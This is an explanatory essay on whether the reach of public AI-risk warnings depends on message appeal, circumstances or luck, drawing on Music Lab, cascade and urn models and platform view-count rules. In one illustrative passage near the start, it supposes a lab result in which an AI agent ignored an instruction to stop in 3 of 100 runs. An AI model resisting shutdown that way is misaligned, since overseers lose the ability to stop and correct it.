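# Luck and quality in the public spread of AI risk messages

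## What would it mean for reach to depend on quality or on luck?

Public warnings about the dangers of advanced AI often say much the same thing, but a few have passed a hundred million views while similar ones got a million or fewer. The difference could come from the messages themselves, from who sent them and when, or from luck. Each explanation needs a clear definition before evidence can count for or against it.

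The warnings concern existential risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Academics, campaign groups, politicians and people who build AI systems issue them. They typically claim that companies are close to building systems far more capable than people and that nobody yet knows how to control them, and they often ask governments or the companies to slow down. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post reproduced in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that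 the company had no plan yet.

### Three meanings of quality

People who believe that good messages spread may mean different things by "good". One is appeal, or how readily people choose or share a message when they cannot see what others chose. Another is accuracy, or how well the message matches the evidence, including how uncertain that evidence is. A third is persuasiveness, or how much the message changes the beliefs or actions of those who see it.

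Which of two messages is better can depend on whether quality means appeal, accuracy or persuasiveness. Suppose a laboratory finds that an AI agent ignored an instruction to stop in 3 runs out of 100. One campaigner posts a ten-second clip captioned "AI now refuses to be switched off". Another posts the 3-in-100 result and notes that the set-up was artificial. The clip has high appeal and low accuracy, and if most viewers laugh and scroll on with their opinions unchanged, its persuasiveness is close to zero. The second post is accurate and hardly anyone shares it, but it may change the minds of most of the forty people who read to the end.

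Appeal is the quality most directly connected to reach, meaning how many times, or by how many people, a message is seen. Persuasiveness and accuracy can also affect reach, since a persuaded reader may pass a message on and an inaccurate message may attract corrections that spread it further. Research on hits has mostly measured appeal. In *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?* (The New York Times, 2007), the sociologist Duncan Watts described an experiment in which he and his colleagues measured a song's "quality" by its popularity among listeners who could not see other people's downloads. A pop song has no accuracy to measure, so what such experiments find about quality applies to AI warnings only as a finding about appeal. It doesn't show whether accurate warnings spread further than inaccurate ones.

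### Luck and the rerun test

Watts also imagined rerunning history many times with the same competitors and the same tastes, and argued that different winners would emerge. On this approach, luck is the variation in reach that would remain if the same person released the same message repeatedly under the same conditions.

This definition of luck works only if "the same conditions" leaves some details free to vary. If every detail were the same, down to the movement of every thumb on every screen, a determinist could object that the outcome would be the same too, leaving no room for luck. One workable choice is to fix the text, the account and its followers, the hour, the platform's ranking software and the day's news up to the moment of release. Luck then covers what happens afterwards, such as which followers open the app in the next few minutes, whether one of them has a large audience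 and decides to share the message, and whether an unrelated story breaks an hour later. This cutoff is a convention, and people who choose a different one will measure a different amount of luck.

In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) tracked 21,685 posts on X (formerly Twitter) in January 2023 and found that the average post gained views fastest 72 seconds after publication. In a second set of about 5,000 posts, the median post took roughly 80 minutes to collect half of its first day's views. A post's reach can therefore depend a good deal on who happens to be online soon after it appears.

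Nobody can rerun a real release, and posting the same warning again is a poor substitute because part of the audience remembers the first post and the news has moved on. The closest alternative is to build several copies of one market and let each develop independently, as Watts and his colleagues did with songs in their Music Lab experiment.

### A simple model of reach

The pieces fit together in one line:

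log₁₀(reach) = appeal + circumstances + luck

Circumstances here means the messenger, the timing and the distribution, including any paid promotion. Reach is on a logarithmic scale because influences on it tend to multiply. An account with ten times the followers may get something like ten times the views, which adds 1 on a log₁₀ scale. If an account's ordinary post gets 100,000 views, that contributes 5. An appealing message adds 0.3, which doubles the views, and bad luck of −0.5 then cuts them to about a third. The total is 4.8, or 63,000 views. With good luck of +0.5 instead, the same post would get 630,000.

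A "share of variance" describes a whole set of messages. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and when the three terms vary independently of one another, their variances add up. Suppose, for illustration, that the variance of log₁₀(reach) across a large set of AI warnings is 1, with 0.2 from appeal, 0.3 from circumstances and 0.5 from luck. Luck then accounts for half the variance, and about two thirds of a message's reruns would land within a factor of five of its typical reach. Appeal would still matter, since a message one standard deviation more appealing than average would get 2.8 times the views, other things equal.

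These shares depend on which messages are compared, so any claim that luck explains some percentage of reach has to specify the set. Among posts from one account on one day, circumstances hardly vary, so the total variance falls to 0.7 and luck's share rises to 71%. Among near-identical warnings from different people, appeal hardly varies and luck's share is 63%. The equation also assumes that appeal and circumstances are independent, which is doubtful. Famous messengers may also write better posts, or pay people who do, and then part of the variance belongs to both terms, with no neutral way to divide it. The equation also leaves out the possibility that appeal adds more to a message's reach when the audience is large.

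Unpredictability and luck are different in this model, though people often confuse them. Reach is unpredictable to the extent that a forecaster with certain information fails to foresee it, and due to luck to the extent that a rerun would change it. In the example, a forecaster who reads only the text, and judges its appeal perfectly, still misses 80% of the variance. Luck accounts for 50%, and circumstances she did not look at account for the other 30%. The error in a forecast like hers therefore gives only an upper limit on the share due to luck. Reach can also be due to luck and still be predictable, since someone who watches the first hour of sharing may forecast the final count quite well, even though the first hour was itself a matter of luck.

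Watts made the stronger claim, arguing that part of the unpredictability is inherent and that neither more information nor better algorithms can remove it. If a campaign's forecasts fail because it has never measured appeal, testing messages before release should help, but if they fail because of luck, testing helps much less and the main remedy is to make more attempts.

### Heavy tails

Reach has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few messages get a large share of the total and the average is far above the typical message's reach. The standard example is the lognormal distribution, where the logarithm of reach follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent influences multiply.

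Suppose reach is lognormal, with a median of 10,000 views and a standard deviation of 1 in log₁₀. The mean is then about 142,000 views, and only one message in eight reaches it. The top 1% of messages, those with more than roughly 2.1 million views, get about 49% of all views, while the bottom half get about 1%. A campaign that releases ten messages has a 90% chance of having none in the top 1%.

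In such a world, the reach of two messages drawn at random differs at least a hundredfold about one time in six. If luck accounts for half the variance, as in the earlier example, two releases of the *same* message differ by that much about one time in 22. Large gaps are far more likely in the comparisons people usually make, because they start from the warning that everybody saw and then look for similar ones that fewer people saw.

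None of this shows that luck affects reach, because differences in appeal could produce the same heavy tail. If only appeal varied, with a standard deviation of 1, the figures for the mean and the top 1% would not change.

Measured distributions are more unequal than the illustration. Measuring them takes a random sample, since keyword searches mostly return popular videos. In *Dialing for Videos*, McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) obtained one for YouTube by generating random video addresses and keeping those that existed. Only 13% of the sampled videos had more than 1,000 views, 4.9% had none, and the sixteen most viewed held over half of all the views in the sample, as the team reports in its summary, *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023). *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026), the newest account of this work, places a video with 150 views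 at the 68th percentile of the platform.

A lognormal curve fits these numbers surprisingly well. IntoTheMinds' *Research reveals YouTube’s most secret stats* gives figures from the original sample that imply a median of 35 views and a mean of 5,868. A lognormal with that median and mean has a standard deviation of about 1.4 in log₁₀ views. It would put 15% of videos above 1,000 views, against the measured 13%, and 68% at or below 150. It would also put 4% above 10,000, the same share as in the sampling team's *How big is YouTube?*. The top 1% of videos on that curve get about 80% of the views. The fit is rough, since the samples come from different years and a lognormal can't include videos with zero views.

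TikTok has been harder to sample. Zheng and colleagues cite an audit of TikTok's own research tool in which more than 55% of the supposedly random videos dated from Saturdays. *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026) got around the tool by collecting over 99% of the posts from one hour, and Zheng and colleagues have built their own random sampler. *Shorter Is Different* (2024) compared how views were distributed across videos on Kuaishou, a Chinese app with a short-video feed like TikTok's, and on Bilibili, another Chinese site, by counting each video's views in its first seven days.

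| | Share of views, top 0.1% of videos | Share of views, bottom 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal illustration | 22% | 7% |
| Bilibili | 28.9% | 2.3% |
| Kuaishou (videos with at least one view) | 58.8% | 1.6% |

Views of text posts on X are at least as unevenly distributed. Half an hour after release, the median post in Pfeffer and colleagues' sample had 7 views and the mean was 46, and about one in 200 had passed 1,000. Zheng and colleagues also cite a comparison that found attention significantly more concentrated on X than on YouTube. All these samples include lecture recordings and clips meant for relatives, so they describe platforms as a whole. Warnings from people who want a large audience have a higher median number of views.

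### What a view counts

A view count is the number of times a post was displayed, and each platform defines a display differently. X's *About view counts* says that a view occurs whenever a logged-in user sees a post in the main feed, in search results or on a profile. Someone who sees a post on a computer and again on a phone adds two views, and authors who look at their own posts add to the count. X does not count views of posts embedded in other websites. Its developer documentation defines the measure as the number of times a post appeared on a user's screen, not the number of unique users who saw it.

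YouTube has changed how it counts views twice in two years. It used to count a view of a Short, its vertical video format, only after some seconds of watching. Tubefilter (2025) reported that YouTube was dropping this minimum, so that a clip that plays for a moment before the user swipes past adds a view. Since 24 August 2026, the same rule has applied to every format, even when a video starts by itself because the user rests the cursor on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). A click, or watching past the first seconds, now counts separately as an "engaged view". Totals for older videos therefore combine views counted under different definitions. Under rules that predate the 2026 change, some plays of paid advertisements also added to the public count (Google, *How engagement metrics are counted*).

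According to Tubefilter, TikTok has been less open about how it counts views, and videos there usually show higher counts than similar videos on YouTube Shorts or Instagram. Kill the DJ's *YouTube Shorts Views Set to Surge as Platform Updates Metrics* states that TikTok counts a view as soon as playback begins.

These rules make comparisons across platforms unreliable. A text post that somebody scrolls past on X counts as a view. The closest equivalent on YouTube may be a thumbnail that a user sees and ignores, which YouTube counts as a thumbnail impression, not a view. According to Google's *Check your YouTube thumbnail impressions and watch time*, an impression counts only if at least half the thumbnail is visible for more than one second.

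View counts are also easily mistaken for counts of people. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described Coxon's posts as "seen by 100 million people", although X counts each time a post is displayed. If each person saw the posts four times on average, 100 million views would come from 25 million people. YouTube does give a video's owner an estimate of unique viewers, based only on engaged views.

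Comparisons within one platform are more reliable. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) put Coxon's thread at 169 million views, 28 times the figure for Jan Leike's earlier thread about his resignation from OpenAI. Both men posted on X, so the gap cannot be explained by platforms defining a view differently.

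## Do the same items succeed when the competition is run again?

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) applied the rerun test to songs in the Music Lab experiment, which they reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a site popular with American teenagers.

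### Eight copies of one market

Visitors saw a menu of bands and song titles. They could click on a title to play the song, and after rating it from one to five stars they could download it for free. Software randomly assigned one in five visitors to an independent group that saw only the names. It randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds" of about 700 visitors each, where a number beside each song showed how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded it. Because every world had the same songs, every count started at zero, and random assignment made the visitors comparable, the worlds amount to eight runs of one competition.

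The songs had to be new to visitors, who would otherwise have known which ones were already popular. Salganik and colleagues drew bands from a music-hosting site and dropped those that had toured widely or attracted many page hits. They then showed the list to a college radio DJ and a music editor, and neither recognised any of the bands or songs.

The market ran in two versions. The grid version (7,149 visitors) showed the songs in random order, so the download counts were visible but easy to overlook. The list version (7,192 visitors) showed them in one column with the most downloaded song at the top. The independent groups saw the same layouts in random order and without counts.

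Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the figures for both versions:

| | Grid, random order | List, most downloaded first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor who saw counts played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that the visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
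| Inequality (Gini) without counts | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Inequality (Gini) in the eight worlds with counts | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the songs shared the downloads. It runs from 0, when all songs get the same number, towards 1, when one song gets everything. At 0.50, two songs picked at random differ on average by as much as the average song's share, which is 2.1% of downloads when there are 48 songs. Showing the counts made every world more unequal than the independent group, and every world in the list version was more unequal than any world in the grid version. Online platforms are far more unequal than any of these worlds. The lognormal illustration of reach in the previous section has a Gini of about 0.90, and the curve that roughly fits YouTube has one of about 0.98.

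Salganik and colleagues measured a song's unpredictability as the average difference in its market share between two worlds, taken over all 28 pairs, and then averaged this over the songs. A song that did equally well in every world scores zero. Small groups differ a little by chance even without social influence, so the team also split the independent group in half at random 1,000 times and measured the differences between the halves in the same way. In both versions, unpredictability was higher in the worlds with counts than between these halves (p < 0.01). It was about 50% higher in the list version than in the grid version, though this difference was not quite significant by the usual standard (p ≈ 0.06).

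For example, Salganik (2008), in *Data from Success and Failure in Cultural Markets*, lists the downloads of "This Upcoming Winter", by the band Ember Sky, in the eight worlds of the grid version: 15, 10, 18, 40, 14, 25, 37 and 28. Two worlds differed by 13 downloads on average, or roughly 1.6 percentage points of market share. If people had chosen independently, sampling error would have given these counts a standard deviation of about 5. The actual standard deviation is 11, which is about 0.21 on the previous section's logarithmic scale, a typical swing by a factor of 1.6. This is a single song under the weaker display, but it suggests that luck played a much smaller role than in that section's illustration, which used 0.7, a factor of five.

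### What the best songs could count on

The songs that did best in the independent group rarely did badly in the worlds with counts, and the songs that did worst rarely did very well. The rest could finish almost anywhere. In his *New York Times* essay, Watts gave the example of "Lockdown", by 52metro, which ranked 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the independent group's top five had only a 50% chance of finishing in a given world's top five.

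The market shares of the most appealing songs were the least certain, because a song had to be good to become a hit at all, and hits varied a lot in size. Salganik and Watts conclude that failure is easier to predict than success.

They also worked out how much a producer would gain from perfect audience testing by imagining an executive who must forecast the market share of all 48 songs in a world of the list version. An executive who knows nothing and gives every song an equal share has a total error of 0.77, on a scale where 2 is the maximum. One who uses each song's share in the independent group as the forecast has an error of 0.65, which is only 16% lower.

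The other 84% is only an upper limit on luck. Hits in the list version were larger than the independent shares implied, so a forecaster who knew this could do better by raising the forecasts for the best songs. The 84% also includes error in the independent shares, which come from about 1,400 people.

In the 2006 paper, a song's "quality" means its market share in the independent group. This measures appeal, not merit, and Salganik and Watts later switched to the word "appeal". The share also includes the appeal of the title, since visitors saw names before they heard anything.

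Appeal also changes with the audience. In 2005 the team emailed 13,546 people who had taken part in an unrelated study, and 2,930 participants joined a smaller version of the list market with two worlds and an independent group. They were older and more international than the earlier teenage participants, and each listened to twice as many songs. Showing counts again raised both inequality and unpredictability, but the winners changed. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad by Dante, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight teenage worlds but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

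The correlation between a song's appeal to the teenagers and its appeal to the new group was only 0.37. Success in a world of one audience was almost useless for forecasting success in a world of the other. Using it cut the forecasting error by 2% in one direction and increased it by 3% in the other. An AI warning's success among software engineers may be an equally poor guide to its success among parents or pensioners. If so, a campaign would learn more by showing its message to a few hundred members of the intended audience than by looking at how the message did elsewhere.

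Outcomes were more predictable with the new group, and Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening explains it. People who sample many songs are likely to come across the good ones whatever the chart shows. If so, luck should matter most where people sample little of what is available, as most people do on a social media feed.

### False counts and random early votes

In the Music Lab worlds, songs gained their leads by accident. A more direct test gives some items a lead on purpose and tracks how they do. Salganik and Watts did this in 2008 in a fourth Music Lab experiment with 9,996 participants. One world kept its true download counts. In two others, the researchers reversed the chart, so that the least popular song appeared at the top with the highest count and the most popular at the bottom with the lowest.

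The false counts sent people to songs they didn't want, after which many stopped looking, whereas true counts helped people find songs they liked. Salganik's totals work out at 1.44 downloads per person in the world with true counts, 1.27 in the independent group and about 1.09 in each inverted world. Faking popularity is an old trick. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* mentions theatre claques, who are hired to applaud, and shill bidders, who place fake bids at auctions.

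*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a test of the idea on a real news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months the researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. An artificial upvote at the start raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no lasting average effect, because some users added more downvotes while others upvoted the comment to correct it.

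Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the team could follow the same users over time and so test whether a high score merely attracted people who like to vote up. They found little sign of this, and part of the effect was a real change in how the same kinds of people voted. But a score is not a view count, and a 25% rise is tiny compared with the gap between a post with one million views and one with a hundred million.

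Early support has had larger effects on fundraising. van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, summarises a set of trials that he and his colleagues published in 2014. They picked projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter that had no donations yet and randomly gave them zero, one or four donations. Projects given four donations later collected 8.16 times as many as projects given none, but only 1.91 times as many as projects given one, and the latter difference was not statistically significant. The first donation therefore had most of the effect, multiplying later donations by about four. The early donations did not change how many projects reached their funding goal.

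On the product review site Epinions, the same team gave good reviews zero, one or four positive ratings. Reviews that started with four collected 1.19 times as many further ratings as those that started with none, but slightly fewer than those that started with one.

Petitions are the closest of these cases to AI campaigning, where open letters and calls for a pause often come with a list or count of signatories. In an experiment by Helen Margetts and colleagues, people who saw a petition with over a million signatures signed it 67% of the time, compared with 62% for a petition with fewer than 100. Van de Rijt reports that signature counts also had minimal effects in later studies. A large count may still help a petition spread by getting it into the news, which the experiment did not test.

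### Does the crowd correct its mistakes?

Van de Rijt uses these results to argue against the usual reading of Music Lab. He accepts that people copy each other, but thinks they copy too weakly to keep a bad option on top. He reasons that an option can keep an undeserved lead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past choices.

Suppose 15% of people would pick option A over option B if they chose alone, but by chance 95% of the early choosers picked A. If later people weigh their own taste and the crowd's choices equally, 55% of the next group will pick A, halfway between 15% and 95%. If that group is as large as the early one, A's overall share falls to 75%. Each later group sees a smaller lead for A and picks A less often, until B is ahead.

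The condition failed in every experiment he re-examined. In Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, participants judged which of three lines matched another after hearing a group give an obviously wrong answer. Only 37% of answers followed a unanimous group, and that fell to 9% when one person in the group answered correctly. In the inverted Music Lab worlds, the swap had favoured the worse song in 20 pairs, and the better song gained on it in all 20.

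Van de Rijt also split the downloads in each of the original eight worlds into an earlier and a later half. In the grid version, the rank correlation between downloads and appeal was 0.57 to 0.69 in the earlier half and 0.73 to 0.81 in the later half. The later range is close to the 0.79 expected when people choose alone. In the list version, the correlation rose in seven worlds and fell from 0.52 to 0.46 in the other.

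He recruited 5,068 people online to see a correction run to its end, and asked them to choose between paired options, such as two pieces of music or two film stars standing for president. In each of the seven pairs, he gave the less popular option a fake lead of about 93% to 7%. The first hundred people picked the less popular option about half the time, and later people picked it less often. By the end, the option that people preferred when choosing alone was ahead in all seven pairs.

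Both sides of this dispute can be right because they measure different things. Van de Rijt looks at which option ranks higher, while Salganik and colleagues look at the size of each song's share. Van de Rijt does not dispute that shares varied from world to world. Audience size matters more to a campaign than rank, and a message can rank first among its kind in two reruns but reach five times as many people in one as in the other.

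His results also depend on everybody being able to see every option. In one more condition, he showed each new participant only what two earlier participants, picked at random, had chosen, together with the counts. If both had chosen A, the new participant had no choice to make and the software recorded another A. In this condition the less preferred option locked in on two of the seven questions, the election and one about environmental measures.

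A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the share of earlier choices that went to A, and let *c* be the chance that someone who can see both options picks A. A new participant sees only A with probability *x*², and sees both with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The chance that the next choice is A is therefore

*x*² + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*c*

which is larger than *x* exactly when *c* is above one half. With *x* = 0.93 and *c* = 0.4, the next choice is A about 92% of the time, against 40% when everyone sees both options. So even where B would eventually win, the correction is very slow. Where the counts push *c* above one half, A's lead grows. On the two questions that locked in, 54% and 55% of people picked the less preferred option, and on the other five it stayed below half.

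Each question ran only once under this rule, so two out of seven is a rough figure. But of all the conditions in these experiments, this one is the most like a social media feed. Someone scrolling through X sees a warning because an account they follow posted or shared it, or because the platform recommended it, and does not see the similar warnings that nobody passed on. Van de Rijt concludes that lock-in comes mostly from limits on what people see, and little from an urge to follow the crowd. Correction in his trials also took hundreds of choices, and posts on X have little time for it, since the median post collects half its first day's views in about 80 minutes.

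### Ranking by estimated appeal

If the display causes the trouble, a better display might remove it. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2015) make this case against the list version of Music Lab in *The Benefits of Social Influence in Optimized Cultural Markets*. They point out that a chart sorted by downloads uses popularity twice, since both the download count and a place at the top attract people. A song that got an early lead by accident gains from both.

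Their alternative separates two parts of appeal. One is the pull of a song's name, written *A*, which makes people click. The other is *q*, the chance that someone who has heard the song downloads it. For a post on social media, the equivalents would be whether people stop scrolling and whether they share the post once they have read it. In a model that other researchers had fitted to the Music Lab data, a visitor picks a song to hear with a probability proportional to

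*v* × (α*A* + *D*)

where *v* is the visibility of its position in the list, *D* is its download count so far and α sets how much names matter relative to counts. Popularity changes what people try in this model, and has no effect on whether they like it.

The procedure estimates *q* by playing each song to ten listeners, and updates the estimate after every later play. Before each visitor arrives, it picks the order of songs that gives the highest expected number of downloads. A song with few downloads but a high *q* can therefore rise above a song that is merely well known. With 50 songs there are far too many orders to check one by one, but Abeliuk and colleagues prove that a fast method finds the best order.

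They tested this in simulations with 50 songs and 20,000 plays, repeating each competition 400 times. When *A* and *q* were unrelated, the song with the highest *q* won with about ten times the downloads of the others, and unpredictability nearly vanished. By contrast, sorting by downloads often turned average songs into hits, and in some runs the best song got very few downloads. Ranking by estimated appeal made downloads more unequal than sorting by downloads did, because the winner's lead kept growing. A very unequal market can therefore be quite predictable.

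Luck mattered again when the songs with the highest *q* had the least attractive names. The winner was then one of the four best songs, but which one varied from run to run. A poor name can also outweigh the advantage of the top position. Suppose one song has *q* = 0.6 and a name with a pull of 0.2, its rival has *q* = 0.4 and a name with a pull of 0.8, and the top position is twice as visible as the next. The better song scores 2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the top position, while its rival scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 in the second, because twice as many people try the rival.

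These are simulations with no human participants, and the model assumes the behaviour that makes the procedure work. Real feeds resemble the procedure in that large platforms rank posts largely by how likely a user is to react, which is closer to estimating *q* than to sorting by total views. But platforms can only estimate *q* from reactions, and most posts get very few.

The median post in the X sample from the previous section had 7 views after half an hour. If each viewer has a 1 in 50 chance of sharing a post, there is an 87% chance that none of the 7 will. For a post that each viewer is twice as likely to share, the chance is 75%. Ranking software can't tell the two posts apart on that evidence, and by the time it could, most posts have stopped spreading. With 10,000 early views, the expected numbers of shares are 200 and 400, a clear difference.

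So ranking by appeal could remove much of the luck for messengers with a large seed audience (the people who see a message directly from its source), but very little for everyone else. A simulated song also had about 400 plays from which its appeal could be estimated, on a menu that never changed, while a warning on X competes with a constant supply of new posts. The *q* that a platform estimates is a rate of reactions, so a feed that estimated it perfectly would favor messages that people like to share, whether or not they are accurate.

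### From songs to warnings about AI

The effect of showing popularity is the result most likely to carry over to AI warnings. Making popularity counts more prominent increased inequality in every experiment where researchers varied it. It also increased unpredictability, though the evidence for this is weaker. Platforms that show view counts and promote whatever is already spreading probably have the same effects on warnings.

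Every side in the dispute accepts that luck can affect which of several nearly identical warnings spreads. Van de Rijt's correction works because people prefer one option, so it cannot work between equally appealing warnings. In the model of Abeliuk and colleagues, the remaining unpredictability comes from items with nearly equal appeal. But the sources of similar warnings usually differ in fame, followers and timing, whereas in Music Lab every band was unknown and every song started on the same day with no downloads. The experiments therefore support a role for luck when competitors are equal, but they do not show that any two particular warnings were.

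The size of the effect doesn't carry over to public messages. About 700 people visited each world and the average song in the list version got 21 downloads, so no song could get more than about 33 times the average. This design made a hundredfold gap between similar songs nearly impossible. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be much stronger in real markets, where marketing and media attention add to it, and the condition with limited exposure gives some support to this. But no experiment here has produced near-identical items whose audiences differ by a factor of 28, as the view counts of Coxon's and Leike's threads did.

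Other differences could make luck matter more or less. A Music Lab visitor could hear and judge a song in a few minutes, but nobody can check a claim about the control of future AI systems that quickly. People who are unsure of their own judgement have more reason to rely on the crowd's, which would make luck matter more. Music Lab also had no campaigners. Organised supporters can deliberately give a message its first shares, and the Kickstarter trials suggest that such help has the most effect when there is no earlier support.

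Choices in Music Lab were private, but sharing a warning about AI shows friends and colleagues where a person stands. On political questions, people also look at who else holds a view. Michael Macy and colleagues studied this influence in 2019 using the multiple-worlds design. They asked Democrats and Republicans in the United States about issues on which the parties had no settled position. In most of the worlds, participants could see which party's supporters had so far been more likely to agree. On some issues, Democrats ended up in favour in one world and Republicans in another, depending on what a few early participants happened to say.

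Who happens to speak first about an AI risk could affect more than how many people hear the warning. If its first prominent supporters all come from one party, people in the other may reject it for that reason, and spreading it further could then strengthen their opposition. Macy's participants answered new questions with no party leaders or news coverage to guide them, so the effect should be weaker once politicians have taken clear positions on AI.

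## How does a small early lead become a very large audience?

An early lead can grow in several ways. People may treat other people's choices as evidence that a message is worth their time, or simply come across popular messages more often. Viewers may share a message, and a platform's software may start showing it to strangers. All of these widen small accidental differences, but only some can produce audiences in the millions.

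### Copying on thin evidence

In an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently showed that this can happen among rational people who have no wish to conform.

Suppose people decide one after another whether to share a warning that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each person has a private hunch that is right with probability 0.6, and can see whether earlier people shared the warning, but not what their hunches were. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

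Say the warning is sound. The first person has only a hunch and follows it. If the second person's hunch agrees with the first person's choice, she makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two hunches cancel out and she tosses a coin. The chances after two people are:

- both share: 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.4 × ½) = 0.48
- neither shares: 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.6 × ½) = 0.28
- one shares: 0.6 × 0.4 × ½ + 0.4 × 0.6 × ½ = 0.24

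A third person who sees two shares will share too, even if her own hunch is that the warning is unsound. Two shares followed by a negative hunch have a probability of 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192 if the warning is sound, and 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.168 if it is not. She therefore puts the chance that it is sound at 53%. Because she would have shared whatever her hunch was, the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him.

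When the first two people choose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the third. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten people is 0.24⁵, which is less than 0.1%. Of all sequences, 0.28 / (0.48 + 0.28), or 37%, settle on the wrong choice. The other 63% settle on the right one, which is barely better than the 60% chance that each person would choose correctly alone. If people could see one another's hunches, a majority vote among 101 of them would be right about 98% of the time.

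These cascades are fragile because later followers add no evidence. A warning with a million shares may carry only the evidence of the first two, and everyone in the model knows this. A public report that contradicts the crowd can break the cascade even if such reports are right only 54% of the time, because the next person then goes back to using her own hunch. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when private hunches are right 75% of the time and there are no public reports, the crowd is right 81% of the time by the thousandth person. One report per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. They also describe farmers in a New Mexico village who took up a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share growing it rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later, after the villagers decided it tasted worse.

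A crowd can be right less often when the first person to choose is slightly better informed than the rest. If the first person's hunch is right 61% of the time and everyone else's 60%, the second person always defers to the first, and so do all the rest. The crowd is then right 61% of the time, compared with 63% if the first person were no better informed than the others. So when many people endorse an AI warning after a respected researcher does, their endorsements may add little evidence beyond that researcher's judgement.

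The cascade model fits sharing fairly well because sharing is a yes-or-no choice. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, explains that when people can choose from a continuous range, each choice usually reveals something about the chooser's information, and cascades don't form. The survey also cites evidence from outside the laboratory, including patients who turned down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue did, and finance professionals in Chicago who followed other people's mistakes over their own signals. But van de Rijt's experiments suggest that most people give their own opinion more weight than the model implies. Social media also differs from the model because users see who shared a post but not who scrolled past it. Most importantly, the model assumes that everyone sees the earlier choices, so it can't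 explain how a message reaches millions of people.

### An urn with two colours

Cumulative advantage, the process by which popular items gain popularity faster, does not require people to reason. It can be modelled with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The colours stand for two equally appealing messages, and each draw stands for a person who shares whichever one she happens to come across.

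If the first ball is red, the next is red with probability 2/3. After two draws, zero, one and two reds are equally likely. After any number of draws, every possible number of reds is equally likely. Red's share of the balls settles down in the long run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. In one run out of five, one colour ends up at least nine times as common as the other. In 7% of runs, the gap is at least as large as the 28-fold gap between Coxon's and Leike's threads.

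Most of the luck comes at the start. If the urn begins with ten balls of each colour, red's final proportion lies between 29% and 71% in 95% of runs. A few extra shares therefore matter far more to a message that has none than to one that already has a thousand.

Differences in appeal change the odds. Suppose each red ball is 10% more likely to be drawn than each blue one, because people like the red message a little better. Starting from one ball each, in about one run out of five blue is still ahead after two million draws. If red balls are twice as likely to be drawn, blue is almost never ahead by then. In the urn, as in Music Lab, luck determines which of several similarly appealing items leads, but it rarely keeps a much worse one on top.

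A platform also receives new messages all the time. Suppose that one share in ten introduces a new message and the rest copy an earlier share at random. The number of shares per message then follows a heavy-tailed distribution, and older messages get more shares on average. A message that appears at the 100th share will on average collect about 63 times as many shares as one that appears at the 10,000th. Real posts age much faster than this model allows, so on X an early lead has to produce a large audience within hours.

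### How far sharing carries a message

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new sharers that each sharer brings in. If each share puts a message in front of 100 new people and one in 200 of them shares it, R is 0.5. With a seed audience of 10,000, 50 people share it with 5,000 more, 25 of whom share it with another 2,500, and so on. When R is below 1 these rounds shrink, and they add up to

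total audience = seed audience × (1 + R + R² + …) = seed audience / (1 − R)

which here is 10,000 / 0.5 = 20,000. Sharing doubles the audience.

A message's appeal matters more the closer R is to 1. If R is 0.5, making people 10% more willing to share the message raises R to 0.55, and the audience grows by 11%. If R is 0.9, the same improvement raises it to 0.99, and the audience becomes ten times as large. The formula no longer works once R reaches 1, because the rounds of sharing don't shrink until the message starts to run out of people who haven't seen it. In a standard epidemic model, a message with an R of 1.2 reaches about 31% of the population.

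Real campaigns seem to have an R below 1. In *Going viral*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives figures from a 2007 analysis by Watts, BuzzFeed founder Jonah Peretti and others. An appeal for donations after Hurricane Katrina had an R of 0.77, which multiplies the seed audience by 4.3. A detergent campaign had an R of 0.04, so sharing added about 4%. Seven advertisements on the Huffington Post had R values from 0.5 to 0.9, which give multipliers from 2 to 10.

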